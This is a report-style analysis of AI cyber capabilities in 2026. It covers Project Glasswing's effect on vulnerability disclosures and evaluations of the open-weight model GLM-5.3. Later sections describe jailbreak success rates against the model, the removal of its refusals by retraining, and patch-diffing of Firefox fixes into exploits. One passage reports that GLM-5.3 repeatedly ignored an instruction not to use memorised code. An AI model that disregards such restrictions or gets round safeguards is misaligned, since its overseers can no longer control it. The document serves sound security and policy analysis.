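Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a window of 168 days would have lasted until 22 September. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) confirms that the weights came out about two weeks after the announcement, which puts their release around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. The head start was about 20 rounds, three and a half weeks shorter than the game's recommended window.

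This assumes that GLM-5.3 was as useful to attackers as Mythos Preview, which is doubtful. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored 54.4% at exploiting them, against Mythos 5's 78.0%. Suppose an attacker with GLM-5.3 finds flaws as fast as one with Mythos Preview but writes exploits at a rate of 0.20, halfway between the rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An exploit then takes 8.2 rounds on average instead of 11.7. This removes about three-quarters of the delay from withholding Mythos Preview, so a somewhat weaker rival can still remove most of the defenders' head start.

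The head start may also have ended as early as mid-May, if attackers could get past the safeguards on OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5. But for the first ten weeks, the gap may have been wider than the game assumes. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June, was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6. Before that release, an attacker who wanted the abilities of Opus 4.6 probably had to get past the safeguards on a hosted model.

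A laboratory has to choose its window without knowing when a rival will release a model. In the game, it should extend the window as long as the benefit of one more round of exclusive access exceeds the 0.05 penalty for it. If there is an even chance that a rival has already released a model by then, the extra round helps only half the time, so its benefit when it does help must exceed 0.10. The possibility of a rival therefore shortens the best window even if no rival appears.

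Rivals are also catching up faster. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. At the 2025 pace, a window of 168 days, or five and a half months, would have ended before rivals caught up. At the pace estimated in July, rivals could catch up before or after the window ends. The July estimate rests partly on only a few simulated networks.

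Commey builds competing models into a formula for the chance that a head start works. It works if selected defenders have protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the window ends. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* per year and attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, then

chance of success = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*W*))

where *W* is now in years. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would hardly do better.

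At Commey's illustrative rate of 2.5 deployments per year, defenders take about five months on average to deploy. If attackers need 143 days on average to get a substitute, the formula gives the 168-day window a 45% chance of success. Keeping the model private forever raises that only to 50%, but helping defenders deploy twice as fast within the same window raises it to 64%. When attackers can get a substitute this soon, a laboratory can do more for users by paying for reviewers, testing and installation than by extending the window.

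Commey favours pre-release less than Landolt and colleagues do, partly because Commey's comparison includes the benefits of open access and attackers who would not get a substitute on their own. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, pre-release in 31%, lasting controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that the strong preference for pre-release in Landolt and colleagues' model depends partly on what that model leaves out. Controlled access did best where many unskilled attackers would misuse an open model, since those attackers are the least able to find a substitute.

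A laboratory's own interests may also lead it to choose the wrong window. Like a software vendor, it bears only part of the damage to users, so it may release too early to avoid what it would lose by waiting. Commey points out that a laboratory that earns money from exclusive access may instead keep a model restricted after the security benefit has gone.

A rival's release is hardest on defenders who join late. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June had about 87 days, or 12 rounds, before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. At the game's rates, a defender with Mythos Preview needs 10 rounds to find one flaw, write a patch and ship it, which leaves users two weeks to install it.

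## What early access did to disclosures and attacks: the data on Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gave a known group of firms a better model on a known date, and public records show much of what later happens to a software flaw. Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of a real head start instead of only modelling them. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London did this in a November 2026 working paper that covers the firms that received Claude Mythos Preview, the outside researchers who search those firms' code, and attackers.

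### Firms with access and firms without it

Mosk collected every CVE published from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, for a total of 177,104. The firms with early access, which Mosk calls the Glasswing firms, are Anthropic, its eleven named launch partners, and IBM, which joined in May.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms. None could join, because Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its models since September 2025. A second group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, that were not named partners. Comparisons with this group end in May, because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

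Counting the Glasswing firms' disclosures before and after the launch would credit the model with everything else that changed in 2026. Mosk therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in a comparison group as a guide to what would have happened anyway. Here is an example with invented numbers of flaws disclosed per month:

| Firm | Before the launch | After the launch | Growth |
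|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | 30 | 90 | 3 times |
| Without the model | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |

If the first firm's disclosures had grown only as much as the second's, it would have disclosed 30 × 1.2 = 36 flaws per month after the launch. It disclosed 90, so the estimated effect of the model is 54 extra flaws per month, or 90/36 = 2.5 times as many. The method assumes only that, without the model, both firms' disclosures would have grown in the same proportion. The firms can differ in size and in how open they are about their flaws.

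Mosk applies this to 280 firms from October 2025 to September 2026 with the equation

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the month effect removes whatever affected everyone that month. The model multiplies disclosures by about e^*β*. Before the launch, the two groups showed no clear difference in growth. When Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero.

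### China's disclosure rules

The comparison would fail if Chinese firms had begun to hide more flaws in April 2026, and Chinese law gives the state strong control over disclosure. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, the present rules date from 12 July 2021 and took effect on 1 September that year. Vendors must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, or share them with any organisation abroad except the vendor.

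According to B2B Cyber Security, experts at the US think tank Atlantic Council criticized the rules, warning that the Chinese state controls hacker groups and could immediately use the reported flaws for attacks.

Strict rules that stay the same do not bias the comparison, because the firm effect removes their influence. Mosk therefore looked for signs that control had changed. People outside China can publish a flaw in a Chinese product without the vendor's help by getting a CVE from an independent issuer such as VulDB. If the authorities had tightened control, Chinese vendors should have published fewer flaws themselves, and the share from independent issuers should have risen. But after the launch, the number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, while the share from independent issuers fell from 63% to 61%. The number of independent researchers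 credited with flaws in Chinese products rose from 50 to 57 a month.

These checks make a sudden clampdown unlikely, though public data can't show flaws that the authorities kept out of every database. The number of CVEs that VulDB issued for Chinese products also fell from 172 in April to 18 in July, then recovered in August. This drop lowered the Chinese count in those months and probably made the Glasswing firms' growth look slightly larger by comparison.

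### Disclosures doubled and fixes did not slow down

The Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

| Type of flaw | Monthly disclosures per Glasswing firm before access | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 2.2 times as many (about 36 more) |
| High-impact | 14 | 2.5 times as many (about 23 more) |
| Usable remotely without an account | 5 | 2.1 times as many |
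| Memory-safety | 8 | 1.9 times as many |

Memory-safety flaws, such as the one in the image library, are the easiest for AI to find because a crash confirms them. Disclosures of other flaws rose at least as much, including those of missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm. So the extra disclosures were not mostly trivial, and they did not come only from the simplest kind of search.

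The raw increase was larger, from 29 to 116 flaws per firm per month. Mosk's main estimate is lower partly because it weights all 13 firms equally, and growth varied widely among them. From June to September, Google averaged 671 flaws a month, up from 70 before the launch, while the Linux Foundation went from 8.9 to 9.5. When large firms get more weight, the estimated effect is about 3.1 times. With so few firms, one unusual case could skew the result, but the main estimate stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 times when Mosk left out each firm in turn.

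The firms seem to have been disclosing new flaws rather than clearing out old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that firms credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month, which is the most direct sign that the model was finding new ones.

To see whether repairs slowed, Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and notes the date of each report. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported this way, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Distributors of the Linux operating system, who had no access to the model, also kept up, passing on fixes in a median of one day.

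Both measures leave out flaws that nobody has fixed and disclosed yet, so they can't show whether a queue is growing. They also give little information about volunteers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Daniel Stenberg's cURL project had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by November. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also points out that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how each source counts. The dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

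### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because their software is important, and such firms also have large security teams and other AI tools. These tools included Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had sold since February and which, like Mythos Preview, Chinese firms could not use. When Mosk included a separate effect from February onwards, the estimated increase from Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to 63%. The lower estimate is probably too low, because partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the February effect includes part of the effect of that early use.

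Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) describes Google's own tool, a system based on its Gemini models that searches the browser's code. Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. Nobody outside Google can tell how many of these were found with Gemini and how many with Mythos Preview. Disclosures still doubled at the other Glasswing firms, but some of them may have used similar tools.

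The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms gives a smaller effect, a rise of about 40%. But it covers only April and May, the first two months of access, when the Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was also modest, at about 27% and then 68%. Most of the growth came later, when the large non-Chinese firms were also disclosing more. Oracle went from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 719 from June to September. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, so it is unclear whether Oracle had Mythos Preview.

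At least one firm in this second group, the internet services company Cloudflare, had early access to the model, although Mosk counts it as a firm without access. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* lists Cloudflare among the partners and reports that it had found 2,000 bugs with the model by May, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations in April, so other firms in the group may have had early access too. If they did, the 40% figure is too low.

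Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts only high- and critical-severity flaws. Notable organisations published about 1,500 of these in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview. This confirms that the surge included serious flaws, but Epoch AI has no comparison group. It also notes that OpenAI's Daybreak programme was doing similar work, so the effect of one model can't be separated from that of AI in general using this count.

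### Flaws that stay out of the public records

Almost none of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs appear in Mosk's data, which contain no Cloudflare disclosures for April and May and about one a month afterwards. A company can fix flaws in software on its own servers without telling anyone. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (2026) reports that large cloud providers routinely do this without requesting a CVE. Google's analysts think public data therefore undercount the flaws that AI finds.

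Other flaws have been found but still need a fix or an announcement. Glasswing's partners said they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The two figures cover different sets of organisations, but the gap is large enough to suggest that repair work delayed disclosure. Mosk therefore treats the doubling as a lower limit on how much the model increased discovery.

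Disclosures can also rise without more discoveries if a firm starts publishing flaws it used to fix silently. Google said in a post quoted in The Hacker News' *Three Recent Chrome Releases Fix 1,442 Flaws* (2026) that it discloses every security bug that reaches the stable version of Chrome, whoever found it. That makes this kind of change in disclosure practice less likely for Chrome, but the other Glasswing firms may have different practices.

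### Outside researchers moved to other code

Large vendors also pay outside researchers a bug bounty for each valid report of a flaw. These researchers did not have Mythos Preview, and those who searched Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and compared them by how much of their 2024 work was on Glasswing firms' code.

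After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the code of firms with early access reported 57% fewer flaws in it than expected from a comparison with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' code, and were no less likely to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that part of the benefit of Glasswing reached firms without the model, because skilled researchers had more time for those firms' software.

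The effect was small for each person. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, it came to about one fewer flaw reported in that code every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch, since their reports on this code were already falling gradually during 2025.

Competition from other outsiders is another possible cause. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm per month, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. By March, Google had received more outside reports about Chrome than in all of 2025, and it changed its bounties to steer researchers towards bugs that its own tools were likely to miss. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reports that in October Google quadrupled its base rates for memory-safety flaws. An experienced researcher might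 well have stopped looking for Chrome bugs because of the competition or the lower pay, even if Google had never used Mythos Preview.

### Attackers did not use the extra flaws

To see whether the extra disclosures helped attackers, Mosk dated attacks using two catalogues of exploited flaws, one kept by the US government and the other by VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms' share. Most of the fall was in zero-days.

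An increase in disclosures can produce this fall by itself. Suppose firms disclose 400 flaws a month and attackers exploit 6 of them, or 1.5%. If a model then finds 800 more flaws that no attacker knew about, and attackers keep exploiting the same 6, the share drops to 0.5%.

The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The model had mostly found flaws that attackers were not using. Fixing those flaws may prevent later attacks. If it does, the number of zero-days would eventually fall, but it had not changed. Mosk suggests that it is too early to see a fall, because attackers had prepared most of this period's zero-days before April. These firms had only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect.

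The count of exploited flaws is also uncertain. It compares the Glasswing firms with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, so it covers only flaws published up to May and misses the months in which disclosures rose most. Mosk's margins of error for the three-month count run from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. The range for the first month after disclosure extends to more than two and a half times the earlier level, so that count does not rule out a doubling of attacks, although Mosk says the counts do.

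The fall in the share also depends on the comparison group. It is statistically clear against the Chinese firms within one month but not within three, and against the large non-Chinese firms within three months but not within one. The Chinese firms are a poor comparison because the first evidence of an attack on their products arrives a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for Glasswing products. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

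In a separate count, VulnCheck similarly found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Its analyst, Patrick Garrity, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number would also be low if the head start had worked and people had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers could use them.

Attackers may yet use more of the extra flaws. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. A standard scoring system also rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Mosk thinks attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding targets. If so, attacks could increase when attackers get better tools, even if disclosures don't.

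Mosk's data end with the vendor's fix, so they don't show whether users installed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* reports on a September survey of 1,300 security leaders. Of those at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 66% admitted leaving high or critical flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue under $250 million. Chainguard, which commissioned the survey, sells software supply chain security. Large companies also have more systems in which to leave a flaw. Still, Rescorla's worry that disclosure adds attacks applies to anyone who postpones updates.

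### Firms left without access

The Chinese firms had AI tools too, but weaker ones. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models write working exploits, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models at the time. Mosk's results therefore measure the advantage of having a stronger model rather than a weaker one, not the advantage of having AI at all. They provide almost no evidence about Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, because the nine in the sample had only ten recorded flaws between them in the year studied.

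Mosk argues that Anthropic's restriction works like an export control, although a private company set it. If developers keep giving their best models first to selected firms in selected countries, the security of a country's software will depend partly on whether its firms are selected. The evidence for harm so far is indirect. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, so Chinese firms fell behind only in relative terms, and Mosk does not show that attackers shifted to targeting them.

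Any harm from Chinese firms' lack of access would also reach people outside China. Most of the flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are in routers and cameras. Attackers take over large numbers of these devices and can use them together to attack targets anywhere, including people who have never bought the products. Outside researchers may have partly made up for the lack of access. Those who had worked on Glasswing firms' code also reported more flaws in Chinese products, but that estimate is based on few researchers.

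The barred firms got a much stronger model when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around 28 August. Mosk's main comparison ends in September, too soon to show whether the model helped them catch up.

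## August to November 2026: GLM-5.3 is released with open weights

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, giving everyone access to a model that could write working exploits. This included the Chinese firms Anthropic had barred, and attackers whom no developer could now cut off. The closer GLM-5.3 was to the closed models, the more of the defenders' head start its release ended. Estimates of its overall capability put it four to seven months behind them, though it matched them on some tasks.

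### How far behind open models were in July

The estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag that Commey cites comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag by finding the closed model whose results an open model matches, then counting the months between the two releases.

Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. Someone with a technical job and little security knowledge could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest typically require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

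The upper end of the estimate comes from the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, about where Opus 4.5 had, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it was new. The best closed models of the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

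AISI has less confidence in the network result than in the short-task results because it has few such networks. The network test also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it couldn't break into the next machine or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They also warn that the lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

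The open models were much cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower price doesn't help an attacker who needs to reach step 32 if the run stalls at step 11. But on the short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so an attacker could make more than twice as many attempts with the same money.

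In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with the weights to follow by the end of the month. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it together on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model gets partial credit for each step towards a full exploit: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing its memory at will, redirecting the program, and finally running commands of the model's own. For the hospital with the flawed image library, a crash means someone has to restart the scan archive, while the last step can give the attacker control of the archive.

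*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last step on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. So in July the best open model could occasionally take over an undefended network once inside, but could not complete an exploit against a modern browser engine.

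### What Z.ai did before it published the weights

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically for security work. SiliconANGLE adds that a separate AI "judge agent" checked that the training challenges had solutions before GLM-5.3 attempted them.

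In the model card, Z.ai nevertheless calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Both accounts can be true, since a company may train a model for a skill and still be surprised by how quickly the model learns it. Two months of further work on GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, more than doubled its scores at writing exploits. Another group with enough computing power and expertise could have tried the same. Developers who test an open model on its release day can therefore underestimate what people will later do with it.

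Z.ai used the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing the weights to test and strengthen its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the AI governance organisation Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. During those two weeks, subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use the model, and eWeek reports that Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. The company also opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service launched with GLM-5.3 that uses the model to search code repositories for flaws.

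| Z.ai's step | What it could do before the weights were public | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week delay | Give defenders some time, and let Z.ai change the model or cancel the release | Nothing more |
| Trained refusals | Stop users who ask for an attack outright | Stop only users who leave the model unaltered |
| Exploit features for vetted partners only | Keep other customers from using them | Restrict customers of Z.ai's own service |
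| Ledger of flaws | Help maintainers repair their code | Protect users who have installed the repairs |

The ledger is the only one of these steps that helps whether or not Z.ai controls the model. It is also a burden, because it lists an average of nine flaws per project and many projects rely on volunteers. Two weeks is too short for most of the repairs to reach users, because the median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days just to install patches that already existed.

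The delay could have done the most good if bad test results could have stopped the release. Retraining a model as an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is a better way to decide whether to release it than counting refusals. But this test is useful only if the developer is prepared to keep the weights private after a bad result, and Z.ai had announced the publication date before it finished its tests.

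The licence puts an extra condition on very large firms. This may protect Z.ai's business from competitors that would sell the model as their own service, but it does little to protect the public, because criminals have no reason to obey it.

### How well GLM-5.3 finds and exploits flaws

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as any closed model at finding flaws. It solved 84.5% of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, which Z.ai uses as a measure of vulnerability discovery, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6%. It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 when given six hours for each. GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. *GLM-5.3* reports only one run of each test, so small differences, such as the 0.9-point lead on CyberGym, mean little.

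CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. It estimated that the model trailed leading US systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Twelve days later Anthropic published tests in which GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits without help has spread to a model without meaningful safeguards. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

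The 12% success rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from repeated attempts, because it is an average over 410 attempts on only 41 flaws. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed nearly three-quarters of the time. If a model instead exploits a few flaws almost every time and the rest never, an attacker targeting one particular flaw might gain nothing from more attempts, while an attacker who can choose among many flaws will look for the easy ones.

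Anthropic also ran an internal benchmark on 100 randomly chosen tasks from open-source projects. To succeed, a model had to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 also scored zero. The difference between four and six successes is too small to show which of the two leading models is better, and four successes against none is only moderate evidence that GLM-5.3 is better than the models that scored zero. The ExploitBench results strengthen that evidence for Kimi K3, which failed on all 41 flaws. It would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so if it had matched GLM-5.3's 12% success rate there. However, different teams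 ran the two tests and may have set them up differently.

In other sessions, Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes one in which GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. These sessions show what the model can do for an expert, but they are weaker evidence of what it can do for a beginner, who may not know which programs to search or when the model has made a mistake.

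A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one into a working attack. This took the model eight hours, cost $20.40, and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. Both flaws were already public, so the attack mainly threatens people who are slow to update. The $20.40 doesn't include the person's expertise, which an attacker would have to learn or hire.

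### Exploits made from Firefox's own repairs

Installing updates promptly doesn't always protect users. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in the open, so a fix can appear in the public code before users receive the release that contains it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a report for Epoch AI, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits before the release shipped. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

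An attacker who did this would have a zero-day in practice, because users have no update to install. The technique is ordinary patch diffing, but it is easier here because the repair is available as source code. The agents in CyberBinGym had only compiled programs, which are harder to understand. An attacker targeting Firefox also needs only one usable repair per release.

Of the tests, this one matters most for bystanders, because hundreds of millions of people use browsers and many other open-source projects also publish their fixes before releasing them. A project can shorten that gap by publishing security fixes only when the new release is nearly ready, but this leaves less time for outside testing. It might also hide a fix's purpose among other changes, but this protects less well against a model that can easily read every change.

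### Long attacks and remembered code

Irregular, an AI security company, tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with many dependent stages, using 13 scenarios that draw on real incidents. In each, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, recover when something fails, and reach a final objective. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts when they broke. It did not refuse any task.

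Closed models have done much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a score of 12 out of 12 in another test of closed models. The scenarios differed, so the ratio between the scores is not very informative, but differences in difficulty probably don't explain the whole gap. Counting a scenario as complete after one success also favors GLM-5.3. One success may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, but an intruder on a closely monitored network may be caught during the first failed attempt.

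To test how GLM-5.3 finds flaws, Irregular also planted some in open-source code and asked the model to locate them. In about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm a possible flaw it had already found. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and look closely at the differences. If a flaw has been in a program since its first release, there is no clean original to remember, so results on planted flaws may overstate how well a model finds real ones.

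The same problem may affect other benchmarks that use open-source code. For its CyberGym test, Z.ai limited internet access and removed the programs' version history, which keeps a model from looking up the answer but not from recalling it from training. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so GLM-5.3 may really match them, even if all of them would do worse on unfamiliar code.

In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. This is a practical danger for a company that wants to use the model for its own defence. An agent that ignores one restriction to complete a task might also ignore an instruction to stay within the company's network, and could then damage someone else's. According to Help Net Security, Irregular advises checking how reliably a model obeys restrictions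 before giving it wider access.

### Why the estimates of the gap differ

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch AI index of cyber ability to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models and matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That lag is longer than CAISI's figure of four months, and Anthropic's results suggest a lag between the two.

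| What was compared | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% | None visible |
| Full exploits for V8 (Anthropic's test) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Just under 5 months between announcement and weights |
| Overall cyber ability (CAISI) | – | Leading US systems | About 4 months |
| Overall cyber ability (Epoch AI) | – | Best earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
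| Exploitation in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 of 869 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 of 869 | Less than half as many solved |
| Multi-stage attacks (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests | Large, but not measured in months |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing GLM-5.3 with different closed models. Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was almost five months old when the weights came out, while Z.ai compared it with newer models. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score of 54.4 is just below the 57.2 that Mosk reports for Mythos Preview and far below the scores that Z.ai lists for Claude Fable 5 (78.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5). So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the model that alarmed Anthropic in April, but not with newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

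Open models come closest on short tasks with a clear target, and fall further behind as tasks get longer. AISI had seen the same pattern in GLM-5.2. CAISI and Epoch AI each combine many tests into one number, and an index that gives more weight to long attacks will show a longer lag.

People whose software is at risk need to know both how GLM-5.3 compares with the best closed model and what it added to the models attackers could already download. Kapoor and colleagues call the second marginal risk. GLM-5.3 added little to attackers' ability to find flaws, since Kimi K3 had already scored 80.0% on CyberGym, but it added a lot to their ability to exploit them. GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70. GLM-5.3 also completed exploits against V8, which Kimi K3 had never done in its official test. GLM-5.3 added less for any attackers who could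 already get past a strong closed model's safeguards, though their accounts on that model could be banned at any time.

### How long the safeguards last

The published version of GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests for harmful help about as often as Anthropic's models do, according to Tom's Hardware. Its refusals are much easier to get around. Using two simple methods, Anthropic's testers got the unaltered model to take part in harmful work in 64% and 92% of cases. They succeeded every time with a copy altered to weaken its refusals. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* cautions that these rates come from different conditions, so the 100% rate doesn't mean that every attempt to misuse the ordinary model succeeds. None of the attempts worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

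Altering the model took about 2,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,400 in computing. The altered copy refused only about 3%, 2% and 12% of the harmful requests in three standard tests. It did as well as the original on scientific questions and scored at most a few percent lower on some of the cyber tests.

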